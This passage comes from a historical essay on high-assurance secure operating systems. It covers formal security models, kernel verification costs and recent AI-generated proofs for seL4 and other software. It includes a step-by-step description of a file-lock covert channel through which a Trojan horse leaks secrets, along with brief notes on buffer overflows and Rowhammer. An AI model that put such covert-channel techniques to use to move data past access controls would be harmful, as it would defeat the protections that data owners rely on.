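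The group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which left the proof of its Unix kernel unfinished, took nearly the opposite approach. It spent less effort on specifications and more on verifying low-level code, and its developers maintained that they could finish with enough resources. MacKenzie and Pottinger attribute the slow progress of such projects partly to immature tools and to researchers who were still learning a new field. Both teams admitted that their proofs were incomplete, which makes the explanation believable. Neither project provides much evidence about buyers, because neither ever had a product to offer.

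Autodin II, by contrast, had a buyer from the start: the Department of Defense, which wanted a network that could carry several classifications of data. In 1976 a team led by Western Union won the contract with a design based on a security kernel and formal verification. The losing team had proposed adding encryption to a network like the Arpanet, ARPA's experimental predecessor of the internet. But the department's request for proposals had not properly defined "kernel" or said what formal verification required, and a dispute over the meaning of "formal specification" ended up in court.

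The winning team included the System Development Corporation (SDC), and one of its participants later described how its early attempts at verification had gone wrong. SDC first gave formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who treated them like code and could not understand them. It then had mathematicians do the formal work separately. The programmers departed from the design and finished first, so the mathematicians wrote their specification from the finished code. A specification written that way cannot be used to find where the code departs from the original design.

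Autodin II, a verified-kernel design that the government had ordered, received its security certification two and a half years late. By then there were doubts about its cost and its ability to survive an attack, and in 1982 the department cancelled it in favor of the encryption-based alternative.

SDC later kept the two groups together on Blacker, a set of network security devices that received an A1 grade in 1991. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the formal team check the programmers' designs and code. The proofs still took skill and patience. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a project member as saying that the team wrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before it was satisfied with them. Better management could therefore reduce the split between proof and programming, though the VAX team ran into it again at about the same time.

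### How LOCK became a mail guard

LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) began much like the VAX kernel and survived by becoming a different product. In 1987 the NCSC awarded Honeywell the contract for a system that would meet or exceed the A1 requirements. The design built on PSOS and other government research. When Honeywell left the computer business in 1989, the team became a separate company, Secure Computing.

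*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes LOCK, which had several of the VAX kernel's weaknesses. LOCK served many users through text terminals and had no windows or graphics. It also had no networking at first, which the designers assumed they could add later. Secure Computing paid to add networking itself in the early 1990s.

In 1993 the company began turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, the military-network mail system that the NSA adopted without a completed evaluation. The emphasis moved from formal assurance to reliability through testing, and the first guard began operating in 1994 after 30 days of stress tests.

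LOCK was much better suited to being a guard than to general-purpose computing. It had introduced type enforcement, which puts processes and data into labelled groups and uses a table to specify which groups may interact. A designer can use the table to force data through a fixed sequence of programs. For example, if only the checking program may both read incoming messages and write to the outgoing queue, no message can leave unchecked. Users also don't expect a guard to run office software or display windows. The spread of networks had made both LOCK and the VAX kernel look outdated, but it gave customers a reason to buy something that could safely connect two networks. The company reused the same security architecture in Sidewinder, a commercial internet firewall.

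Smith was one of the project's engineers, so he knows it well but is not impartial. He is less reliable about other people's systems. For example, he writes that Digital's kernel "found its way into at least one commercial product", the VAX 8800, but according to Lipner the kernel was cancelled before it went on sale. Smith may have been thinking of the processor changes made to support the kernel.

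### Blind alley or neglected technique

The builders disagree about the technology as well as the market. Lipner concluded in 2015 that the Orange Book had diverted researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", including mandatory security, formal models of it and excessive documentation. Karger and Schell had concluded nearly the opposite in 2002, arguing that the industry was suffering from attacks their 1974 report had predicted. They said that products of the time lacked many of the protections Multics had offered, and also lacked the verified kernel they considered essential.

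Much of their evidence concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers can use this to make the program run their own instructions. Multics was written mostly in PL/I, which requires programmers to declare a maximum length for text and cuts off anything longer, while in C, the language of Unix, programmers have to check the length themselves. The Multics hardware could also block the execution of anything stored as data. The Multics stack, which records where each routine should return, grew in the direction that made an overflow less likely to overwrite the return address.

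These are good arguments for the engineering of Multics, but they do not show that mandatory access control was worthwhile. A system can have either memory protection or security labels without the other. Lipner's list of blind alleys does not include memory protection, and he admires careful layering. The two verdicts therefore conflict less than they first appear to, but they do conflict over mandatory control and the verified kernel. On those, Karger and Schell argue mainly from what a determined attacker can do, and Lipner from what customers would accept. The backdoor that reached the Pentagon is strong evidence for their point about attackers, but it does not bear on his point about customers. Schell also had a longstanding stake in the answer, because he had spent many years on GEMSOS, another A1 kernel.

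Karger and Schell offer one explanation for weak adoption. Honeywell shipped the mandatory controls to every customer as part of standard Multics, so application developers had to make sure their programs worked with the controls. Other vendors sold such controls as an option, and many developers did not know they existed. This would explain why other vendors' labelled systems had so little software. However, Tom Van Vleck, who helped put the controls into Multics, told Neumann that he had never used a Multics system with them switched on.

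Van Vleck called multilevel security on a large shared computer "very expensive, frustrating, and ineffective". His example was Dockmaster, the Multics machine on which the NCSC's evaluators discussed the Orange Book with vendors. He says the NSA's attempts to use multilevel security there led to local changes in the rules that were probably "illegal". If he is right, the agency that evaluated vendors' mandatory controls could not work within the rules on its own machine.

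Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher, was blunter and called multilevel security a dead end. About 25 years earlier, at AT&T, he had tried to build a multilevel system to control access to sensitive company data, but he gave up because it needed trusted programs in many places to move information between levels. Too many people would have had to write those programs, and he had no assurance that they would get them right. A slide from one of his 1997 talks, *What to Do?*, already described the Orange Book's security model as inappropriate and called for a new model, products that used it and customers willing to buy them.

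Bellovin also recalled rereading the Orange Book after the Internet Worm, a self-spreading program, disabled much of the network in 1988. He concluded that nothing in the book would have stopped the worm. A more senior colleague replied that B3 would have, because it required a thorough search for bugs, but Bellovin didn't believe any search could be that thorough. One of the worm's methods was a buffer overflow, so the Multics protections that Karger and Schell describe might have blocked that method. But the Orange Book did not require those protections, so his criticism of the criteria holds.

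Neumann had worked on both Multics and PSOS and hoped to revive multilevel security on CHERI, a newer processor design with capabilities built into the hardware. The contributors were friends and colleagues, which makes them a poor sample of the field. But he published their pessimism in a report intended to encourage new work, so he evidently did not choose them for agreeing with him. Butler Lampson, an influential systems researcher then at Microsoft, had been similarly dismissive in *Perspectives on Security* (2015), describing the decades since 1982 as a continued "misguided search for perfection".

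In his contribution to the collection, Marvin Schaefer mostly disputes details of the Orange Book and gives no overall verdict. One of those details is its limit on how fast data may leak by routes that the access rules don't cover. He attributes that limit to Schell and says that he and Daniel Edwards, who also worked on the Orange Book, did not agree with it.

These accounts contain very little from people who used the systems for their daily work. Van Vleck recognised the gap and suggested interviewing staff at Canada's Department of National Defence, which was still running Multics in 2000. The closest substitute is in Schaefer's memoir. In 1967 and 1968 he flew to the Pentagon almost every week to help military staff with ADEPT-50, an early SDC time-sharing system. It automatically gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened during the session, and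 limited access to people who were allowed to read all of those files. Users found this confusing and frustrating, because they would save a file and then discover they could not open it again, or that nobody else could.

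## Where the formal security models did not fit real work

The Pentagon staff could not reopen their own files on ADEPT-50 because the system was applying its classification rule correctly, so better code would not have helped. Later secure systems had similar difficulties. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, issued by the Naval Research Laboratory in 1981, noted that nearly every project to build a secure system for classified data included a formal mathematical model of security. Even a perfect implementation would not suit the work if the model did not.

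### The two Bell–LaPadula rules

Most American projects followed the model that Bell and LaPadula developed at MITRE in the early 1970s. It gives every subject and object a security level. A level consists of a rank, from unclassified to top secret, and a set of compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons data. One level is at least as high as another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments.

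The model has two mandatory rules:

- **No read up** (the "simple security property"): a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- **No write down** (the "\*-property", pronounced "star property"): if a subject can read one object and write to another at the same time, the level of the object it writes to must be at least as high as the level of the object it reads.

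A program that is reading a confidential file may therefore write to confidential, secret and top-secret files, but not to unclassified ones.

Paper offices had an equivalent of the "no read up" rule but not of "no write down". An officer who has read a secret report may write an unclassified letter, and the military trusts the officer to keep the secrets out of it. Bell and LaPadula did not extend that trust to programs, because any program might be a Trojan horse, so their model restricted an officer's software more than the regulations restricted the officer.

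Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and every operation preserves them, the system cannot reach a state that breaks them. So a designer could check each type of operation once instead of every possible sequence of operations. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel built to such a model would withstand even attacks its designers had never thought of.

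### Programs that have to break the rules

A print spooler collects files to be printed and puts each one in the queue for a suitable printer. Suppose a computer has a top-secret printer in a guarded room and an unclassified printer in an open office. The spooler must read top-secret files, so it must run at the top-secret level under the no-read-up rule. It can then read an unclassified memo but cannot put it in the unclassified printer's queue, because that would be writing down. If the spooler runs at the unclassified level instead, it can write to that queue but cannot read the top-secret files.

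The designer could build a separate printing path for each level, but MacKenzie and Pottinger report that designers of multilevel time-sharing systems had to exempt programs such as the spooler from the "no write down" rule. These exempt programs are called trusted subjects. The need for them became clear when MITRE applied the model to its small demonstration kernel, and Bell conceded that simple rules had to be refined to fit reality.

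The exemption removes the rule's protection. If the spooler contains a mistake or a Trojan horse, it can send a top-secret file to the printer in the open office, and the kernel will allow it. Someone therefore has to verify the spooler as well as the kernel, along with backup programs and network interfaces, which also handle data at several levels. Honeywell's SCOMP had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and about 10,000 more lines of trusted software outside it. That software doubled the code on which security depended, though not all of it was necessarily exempt from no write down.

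The code outside the kernel is also harder to specify than the kernel, which has to enforce the same two short rules everywhere. Before verifying a spooler, the verifier has to define what keeping security levels apart would mean for that program, and a backup program needs a different definition. Lipner describes the resulting dilemma, in which systems without exceptions were unusable but the exceptions undermined the soundness of the model.

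### Leaks that obey the rules

Information can also leak when no program is exempt and every access is legal. Lampson named these routes covert channels in 1973.

One such channel uses an ordinary file lock. A top-secret program and an unclassified program both have access to an unclassified file. The top-secret program may read the file but not write to it. To prevent garbled data, the operating system refuses to let anyone change a file while another program is reading it. A Trojan horse in the top-secret program can exploit this as follows:

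1. To send a 1, it opens the file for reading. To send a 0, it leaves the file alone.
2. At an agreed moment, the unclassified program tries to write to the file.
3. If the system refuses, the unclassified program records a 1. If the write succeeds, it records a 0.
4. The two programs repeat this for the next digit.

Neither program has broken a rule. The lock carries the information, but the model does not count the lock as an object because nobody intended it to store data. Such channels are usually slow, but even a slow one can leak a short secret. At ten attempts a second, this one would transmit a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length at the time, in under six seconds.

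The designer can close the channel by giving each level its own copy of the file, but the system then spends storage and processor time keeping the copies up to date. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that such measures often slowed systems badly for legitimate users. The builders of a kernel for IBM's System/370 concluded that the best they could do was reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths", and the VAX kernel's designers added countermeasures that made timing signals harder to read. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* says that nobody has conclusively proved that a fast system without covert channels is impossible, but that there are no working examples. The evidence for this obstacle therefore comes from experience, and the obstacle mattered mainly to buyers who expected an enemy to plant software inside their most secret programs.

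Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI tried to account for these leaks in the model itself. Under their definition, called noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can see. The file lock fails this test. Honeywell first used the definition on a real system in LOCK, but critics complained that it made the conflict between security and usefulness worse. The definition counts every visible effect of sharing as a violation, but people had bought time-sharing computers to share them.

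### What nobody can decide in general

Discretionary control also has a theoretical difficulty. An owner gives a colleague access to a file, the colleague passes it on, and programs create new files and users along the way. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a particular right could ever reach someone who should not have it.

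"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represented a system as a table of rights with a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that did not already contain it.

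The proof shows that such a table can simulate any computer program. Each square of the program's memory becomes a subject, with a row and a column in the table. One right stands for the symbol in a square, another marks the program's current position, and others link neighbouring squares. The commands carry out the program's steps, and the last one adds the forbidden right to the table only if the program halts. A procedure that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

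The theorem rules out a universal test, but particular systems can still be proved safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found restricted classes of systems for which a test exists. Safety is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. It is also decidable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, because the number of possible tables is then finite, although checking them can take impractically long. In the same year, other researchers described take-grant, a scheme with a few fixed rules for passing on rights, in which testing time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

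MacKenzie and Pottinger present the theorem as an answer to Lampson's question about confining a program, but it concerns only rights in the table and does not cover signals sent through locks or clocks. It also does not explain well why mandatory systems failed. When labels are fixed, the "no write down" rule blocks a direct copy from secret to unclassified however the owners rearrange their permissions, so the theorem is, if anything, an argument for mandatory control.

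### System Z

In the mid-1980s John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory criticized the Basic Security Theorem. He imagined a computer, System Z, that responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level and then granting the request. Because everything now has the same level, nobody is reading up or writing down. Each state satisfies both rules, so System Z counts as secure under the theorem even though any user can read anything.

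Defenders of the model replied that it assumed tranquility, a condition Bell and LaPadula had discussed, under which an object's level does not change while the object is in use. System Z violates this condition. Bell also argued that the model was meant to describe the requirements of real systems, not to serve as a set of axioms that guaranteed security, so nobody should build a system that declassified everything on request unless someone required it.

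That is a fair defence of how Bell and LaPadula used their model, but McLean had still found a gap in what the theorem proves. The two rules restrict access under a given set of labels, and a separate rule is needed to govern who may change the labels. If nobody may change them, System Z is impossible, but so is releasing one harmless paragraph from a secret report. If some people may, the important decisions depend on a policy that the two rules do not contain.

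### What banks needed

Banks worry less about a teller who reads a balance than about one who changes it. In MacKenzie and Pottinger's terms, the military mainly wanted confidentiality (preventing unauthorised disclosure), while banks wanted integrity (preventing unauthorised changes). The Bell–LaPadula rules do little for integrity. They even allow a program to write to an object above its own level, so an unclassified program could damage a top-secret file without breaking either rule.

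MITRE's early work had also included a model of integrity, which reversed the secrecy rules so that less trusted programs could not alter more trusted data. But a bank teller has to alter balances all day. The bank cares about how the teller alters them, and levels do not control that.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published an alternative based on bookkeeping. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only by running approved procedures, and the system lists which users may run which procedures on which data. A teller might be allowed to change an account with the deposit procedure, which always makes the matching entry elsewhere in the books, but not with a text editor. Another procedure checks that the data are consistent, for example that yesterday's total plus deposits minus withdrawals equals today's total. The model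 also separates duties, so the clerk who orders goods cannot approve the payment for them.

Security levels alone cannot express these rules. The teller's clearance and the account's label are the same whether the teller uses the deposit procedure or the editor, so the Bell–LaPadula rules treat both cases alike. LOCK's type enforcement comes closer because its table can allow only the deposit program to write to the accounts.

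But Clark–Wilson does not make assurance easier, because someone has to certify that each approved procedure keeps the accounts correct. In a military system, only a few programs, such as the spooler, were supposed to need this individual scrutiny, but in a bank every program that updates an account would need it. The model explains why military labels did not suit banks, but banks might still not have paid for a high-assurance system designed around their own rules. Commercial buyers showed little interest in high assurance of any kind.

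### The Military Message Experiment

Military e-mail tested the Bell–LaPadula rules in the kind of organisation they were meant for. Congress investigated military communications after slow messages worsened the crises over two American ships, the USS Liberty and the USS Pueblo, in the late 1960s. The Navy, ARPA and the Pacific command then set up the Military Message Experiment to find out what a headquarters needed from e-mail. Three research groups designed competing systems. The winner, SIGMA, came from the University of Southern California and ran at the command's headquarters in Hawaii from May 1977 to September 1979, with 25 terminals.

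SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system, but its designers made it behave towards users as if it ran on a security kernel. Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff (1982) acknowledged in *Military Message Experiment* that the enforcement was not rigorous enough for certification, but considered it good enough to show how the rules affected people's work.

The strict rules caused trouble before the system was installed. An officer may want to send an unclassified reply to a secret message. *HERMES Security Design* (Miller 1979), which describes one of the losing systems, explains that the reply command normally copies the subject line from the original. The rules forbid moving text from a secret object to an unclassified one, so the officer would have to retype it. Miller reports that all the participants in the experiment agreed that nobody could build a workable message system that rigidly enforced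 the model.

Searching had a similar problem. *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) gives the example of a user who searches a secret file for messages about some topic and finds an unclassified one to edit. Because the search ran at the secret level, the system may not pass the message's number to the unclassified editing program. The user has to read the number off the screen and type it in, which still moves the information down to the unclassified level. Ames and Oestreicher concluded that the system might as well pass the number directly, in a fixed format and only after the user pressed a special key.

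SIGMA had a trusted process that could write information to a lower classification level under controlled conditions. To downgrade a text, for example, it showed the user 19 lines at a time and asked for confirmation. The terminal screen had several windows, which could be at different levels, and lights that showed the level of whatever the user was typing.

Lipner wrote in 2015 that the experiment had shown a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model to be "almost unusable" for e-mail and hard to use securely. But Wilson and colleagues had concluded earlier, from interviews and observation, that the restrictions were "tolerable" and did not make the system less useful or convenient. None of the users minded choosing a classification when they started a message, and only a few objected to reviewing text before downgrading it. Users did complain about slowness early in the experiment. In tests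 before its selection, SIGMA had responded adequately to only one or two people at a time.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "almost unusable" refers to the strict rules, which the designers had abandoned after early discussions with users. The officers in Hawaii used a version with exceptions. They also all worked in a top-secret area, which Wilson and colleagues thought made them less conscious of security than people who regularly dealt with uncleared coworkers. People in an office with both cleared and uncleared staff might have found the controls more of a burden.

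Lipner's other criticism, that the system was hard to use securely, has better support. Few users understood the security model or the purpose of the confirmation keys, partly because the people who had received the most security training had moved on before the system was fully working. Users regarded the keys as a nuisance. The keys were meant to help a person notice if a program tried to declassify something improperly. A user who presses the key without knowing why is a weak check on a Trojan horse, although requiring a keypress still limits how much the program can leak.

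The experience led researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory to start from the application. *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean, 1984) defined security in terms of messages and users' roles instead of an operating system's subjects and objects. The model treats lowering a classification as a normal operation that only a user with the right role may perform. This deals with the gap that McLean exposed with System Z. But nobody built a trustworthy implementation, so the model's practical value remained unproven.

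HERMES, the losing system that Miller described, is the best evidence of how much the design of the controls mattered. Its developers at Bolt Beranek and Newman let military and civilian users try a first version in which each part of a message could have its own classification. The users had to move between levels as they wrote, and they found the frequent confirmations "very annoying". They had expected the computer to choose the right level. In the second version, each message had a single classification, except for its address fields, which were unclassified. The system changed levels automatically and rarely asked for confirmation. Miller reports that users were much more satisfied but gives no numbers, and the developers were judging their own work.

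Both versions of HERMES followed the same security policy, with the same exception that let users write data to a lower classification level if they confirmed it. One could predict from the Bell–LaPadula rules that an unclassified reply could not copy a secret subject line, but not that users would dislike one version and accept the other. The developers, who had thought their first design elegant, learned this only by letting people use the system.

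## Measurements of speed and of the cost of proof

The officers who tried SIGMA in Hawaii tolerated its security rules but complained about the wait. Two common explanations for the failure of secure kernels are that they were slow and that proving them correct took too much work. Both are easier to test than most of the reasons the builders gave, because several projects recorded how fast their systems ran and how many hours people spent on them.

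### How much speed the kernels lost

The largest slowdowns were in kernels that made one computer behave like several. KVM/370, a security kernel for IBM mainframes, ran at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of VM/370, the ordinary IBM product it was based on. VM/370 also simulated several machines, so the loss came from reorganising it around a security kernel. Digital's VAX kernel ran at 30 to 90 percent of the speed of Digital's standard operating system, VMS, running directly on the hardware. VMS did not simulate machines, so this figure combines the slowdown from virtual machines with the slowdown from security.

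The VAX kernel defended against covert timing signals by blurring the clocks that programs could see, which took 5 to 6 percent of the processor's time.

A customer in 1990 would have lost more speed than these figures suggest, because the VAX kernel ran only on older models. If a newer VAX was three times as fast, for example, a kernel running at 60 percent of native speed on the old one would have given the customer a fifth of the newer machine's speed. Most of that loss would have come from the project's delays rather than the kernel's overhead.

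After some tuning, LOCK reached about 97 percent of the speed of a comparable Unix system on a commercial benchmark for multi-user machines. The government had wanted at least 80 percent. The comparison favored LOCK, because it made its access decisions on a separate processor, while the Unix machine had only one processor. LOCK still did not succeed as a general-purpose system, and Smith writes that by 1991 it was "a solution looking for a problem".

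In 2001 SELinux's developers published benchmarks that compared Linux with and without their additions. The extra checks noticeably slowed tests that repeated one short operation, such as opening a file or passing data between two programs, but only slightly slowed longer jobs, such as compiling a Linux kernel or serving web pages. SELinux caches recent decisions, so a program that repeats an access rarely triggers a full policy look-up. The developers had an interest in a good result, but SELinux was public and anyone could repeat the tests.

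seL4 had a different speed problem to overcome. Because file systems and drivers run outside the kernel, a program that wants to read a file has to send a message to another program, and the kernel has to deliver it. Early microkernels (kernels built this way) did this too slowly to compete with conventional ones. When Heiser and the rest of the seL4 team described their proof in 2010, they reported that seL4's speed was comparable to that of other fast kernels in the same family. In 2026 Heiser wrote that seL4 sets the benchmark for microkernel performance. The proof adds no work while the kernel is running. It can even save time, because programmers can leave out a check once they have proved that it would always succeed.

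These comparisons are with other microkernels, but most potential customers would be switching from Linux and would want to keep their device drivers. LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, but Heiser acknowledges that this is slower. The proof also covers the kernel only when it runs on one processor core. Someone with a 16-core server has to leave 15 cores idle or use a configuration without a complete proof. Leaving the cores idle loses much more performance than SELinux's overhead does.

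Slowness was a serious obstacle for KVM/370 and the VAX kernel, but it explains little about mandatory access control after the 1990s. If the developers' benchmarks are representative, administrators who turned SELinux off gained almost no speed on ordinary work. The single-core limit could still keep seL4 out of large servers. It matters less in small embedded computers, such as those in cars and drones, where seL4 is used.

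### What seL4's proof covers

The seL4 team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies what each operation does but not how. For the scheduler, which chooses the next program to run, it allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready or to sit idle. The second specifies the method, which for the scheduler is to search the queues in order of priority and let programs of equal priority take turns. The third is the C code.

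The team then proved that each description is faithful to the one above it. Let *s* be a state of the C program and *σ* the corresponding state of the description above it. Whenever the code can move from *s* to *s′*, the description must allow a move from *σ* to some *σ′* that corresponds to *s′*. If the kernel starts in a state that corresponds to one in the abstract description, it can never do anything that the abstract description rules out. The proof assumes that user programs may make any change to any memory they can reach, so the result holds for hostile programs as well as faulty ones.

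It follows that the kernel's C code contains no buffer overflows, never crashes and never fails to return from a call, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Checking the C code against the second description uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and automated analysis. Most of the 160 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. This supports James Anderson's 1972 argument that testing alone could not show a kernel to be secure.

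In 2010 the team still had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions. A later tool proved that the machine code matches the meaning the proof gives to the C code. The team also proved that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. That partly answers Neumann's objection that a code proof is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. But Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal.

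The proof also depends on parts of the system that nobody has proved correct. It assumes that the processor behaves as specified. A faulty chip can break the guarantee, and so can Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. The 2010 version also assumed that 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code were correct. If the boot code starts the kernel in a state the specification does not allow, the theorem no longer applies.

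The proof also does not cover timing, because the formal description of the processor gives each instruction's result but not how long it takes. The proof therefore cannot rule out the kind of signal that the VAX team blurred its clocks to prevent. As of March 2026, it also did not cover the newer mechanism that limits each program's processor time, but Heiser expected that verification to be finished in 2027. Work on timing channels and multicore processors was in progress.

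### The labour of a code proof

The part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. It has 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The team spent another nine person-years on research, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. The table converts these totals into lines of verified C, assuming 220 working days a year.

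| Effort included | Person-years | Lines per person-year | Lines per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, research and reusable tools | 20 | 425 | 1.9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 | 773 | 3.5 |
| Team's estimate for a similar kernel | 6 | 1,417 | 6.4 |

Reported rates in the 1980s for Gypsy, the specification language and proof software that the LOCK team also used, were 2 to 6 lines a day. The seL4 figures cover almost the same range, depending on how much of the work one counts.

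The comparison is rough because projects count lines differently and a line of Gypsy does not contain the same amount of logic as a line of C. The seL4 totals also exclude about two and a half person-years of designing, specifying and coding the kernel, while the Gypsy rates may include such work. The guarantees differ too, since a Gypsy user could prove a few chosen properties of a small program, while the seL4 team had to prove that the C code matched a complete description of a kernel. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures whether proof writers became more productive, but the figures show no large increase in lines per day. The clearer advance is that the seL4 team finished its proof of a whole kernel, whereas the UCLA group had left its proof unfinished.

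Heiser cites an empirical study which found that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification quadruples the work. A likely reason is that every operation must preserve every invariant, a fact that must always be true, such as that two objects never overlap in memory. A new feature usually adds both operations and invariants, and twice as many of each means four times as many combinations to check. By this rule, a specification 1,000 times as large would take a million times the effort, which puts a kernel like Linux far out of reach of the same method.

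Dividing a system into modules reduces the work of proof. If a specification of size *n* takes effort proportional to *n*², then *k* separate modules of equal size take *k*(*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*, so ten modules would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Dividing the system also helps little inside seL4, whose functions depend heavily on one another.

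Dividing code into modules is more useful outside the kernel. Most components in one LionsOS design have fewer than 500 lines of code. A LionsOS Ethernet driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Because seL4 isolates the components, researchers can verify each one separately, and early trials suggest that automated tools can do much of the verification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes another way to scale up verification, by generating an application's code and its proof together.

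Neumann had also objected that a vendor would have shipped several new releases by the time anyone finished a proof. According to the seL4 team's records, the delay depends on the change. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, address spaces and support for the processor's memory tables required one and a half to two person-years of new proof work. A change to how programs reply to each other affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke important invariants, and re-verification took about a person-year. Neumann's objection is therefore much stronger for a product whose basic design keeps changing than for a kernel that gets small additions.

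The total effort is not prohibitive for a small kernel. The team estimated that designing, building and proving a similar kernel would take eight person-years, compared with four for a kernel of that size with no special assurance. Even so, Heiser thinks only highly reusable software can justify such an effort.

### What assurance added to LOCK's budget

The LOCK project kept a detailed record of the cost of an Orange Book design proof because its government contract required staff to log their hours against more than 300 tasks. The work from 1987 to 1992 cost about $23 million. Formal specification, proof and matching the specification to the code took 37,581 hours, which added 58 percent to the cost of developing the trusted software. High-assurance tasks and special checks on the encryption unit together added 26 percent to the labour of the whole project, not counting management and hardware.

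At 1,800 hours per person-year, LOCK's formal work took about 21 person-years, close to the 20 for seL4's proof and tools. The seL4 team produced a complete code proof for 8,500 lines, while LOCK's team produced a design proof for a trusted computing base of almost 116,000 lines and matched the specification to only part of the code. LOCK's team had tried to write specifications at the level of the code, but these were too complex for the Gypsy software of the late 1980s.

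LOCK's extra cost was affordable only if it sold enough copies. High-assurance tasks took about 21 percent of the hours in that total. If they took the same share of the $23 million, they cost about $4.8 million. Spread over 30 copies, slightly more than SCOMP sold, that would be $160,000 a copy, but over 100,000 copies it would be $48. The cost of assurance therefore could not have kept LOCK out of a large market, although it could easily have made a small one unprofitable.

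Formal work found 68 percent of the flaws the team detected in LOCK's multilevel security, while integration and testing found 11 percent. The comparison is biased towards formal methods because LOCK's testing was limited, and more thorough tests on the mail guard later found numerous further flaws in the same mechanism. During the guard's development, only 14 percent of all the flaws detected were of a type that formal methods could have found. The specifications covered security properties but not reliability or speed, which mattered just as much for delivering mail.

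Proof also disrupted the schedule. The team could not delay programming until the formal work was finished, so it did both at once and completed the proofs during system testing. A design flaw that a proof exposed at that stage usually required bigger changes than one found by a test. The proof software was also slow, and one mathematician used three computers at once to check three separate proofs.

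### AI-written proofs

Language models have since greatly reduced the effort that some proofs require. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explained that the task suits them because their mistakes do no harm: a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Tom Smith's DevOps.com article *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) refers to a billion. Either count is hundreds of times the size of seL4's original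 proof.

The property Claude proved was much simpler than seL4's. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs test programs on many generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is much stronger than any result from testing. But the test programs already existed, and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library, so nobody had to work out what each library was supposed to do. A kernel that granted every request, like McLean's System Z, could also be proved not to crash.

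Researchers have also tried using AI to prove seL4's theorems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on individual steps from existing proofs. Given what remains to be proved, the model suggests the next step and the proof checker Isabelle runs it. If the step fails, another program tries to repair it. Other tools discard attempts that a counterexample rules out, and the system continues from the most promising one left.

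The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in its seL4 test set. An earlier project that also trained language models on seL4's proofs had proved 88 of 1,077 theorems. When experts worked with the system, their proof-writing effort fell by 79.8 percent on average. *PROMISE* (2026) used 223 seL4 theorems in another test of AI-written proofs, partly because such proofs have to work inside a large and constantly changing collection.

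These results do not mean that AI could have done 80 percent of the original seL4 project, because He and colleagues gave their system the exact statement of each theorem and the libraries it needed. The original team had to discover many of those statements. The first of its two proof stages took almost three quarters of the effort, and 80 percent of that stage, or roughly 60 percent of the total, went into establishing invariants. That work included proving the invariants, which AI can now do much faster, and finding out which ones were needed, which the experiment did not test. The system also learned from thousands of proofs that people had already written for seL4, which would not exist for a new kernel.

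*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for a harder specification, covering security properties of the library that implements the Signal encrypted messaging protocol. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without human guidance, and a separate agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications.

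The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof checker must assume are correct. There are about 250 lines of proof for each of these trusted lines, but the trusted part is still roughly three times as long as seL4's C code. If a trusted line is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Other projects can reuse the processor description but will need their own specifications.

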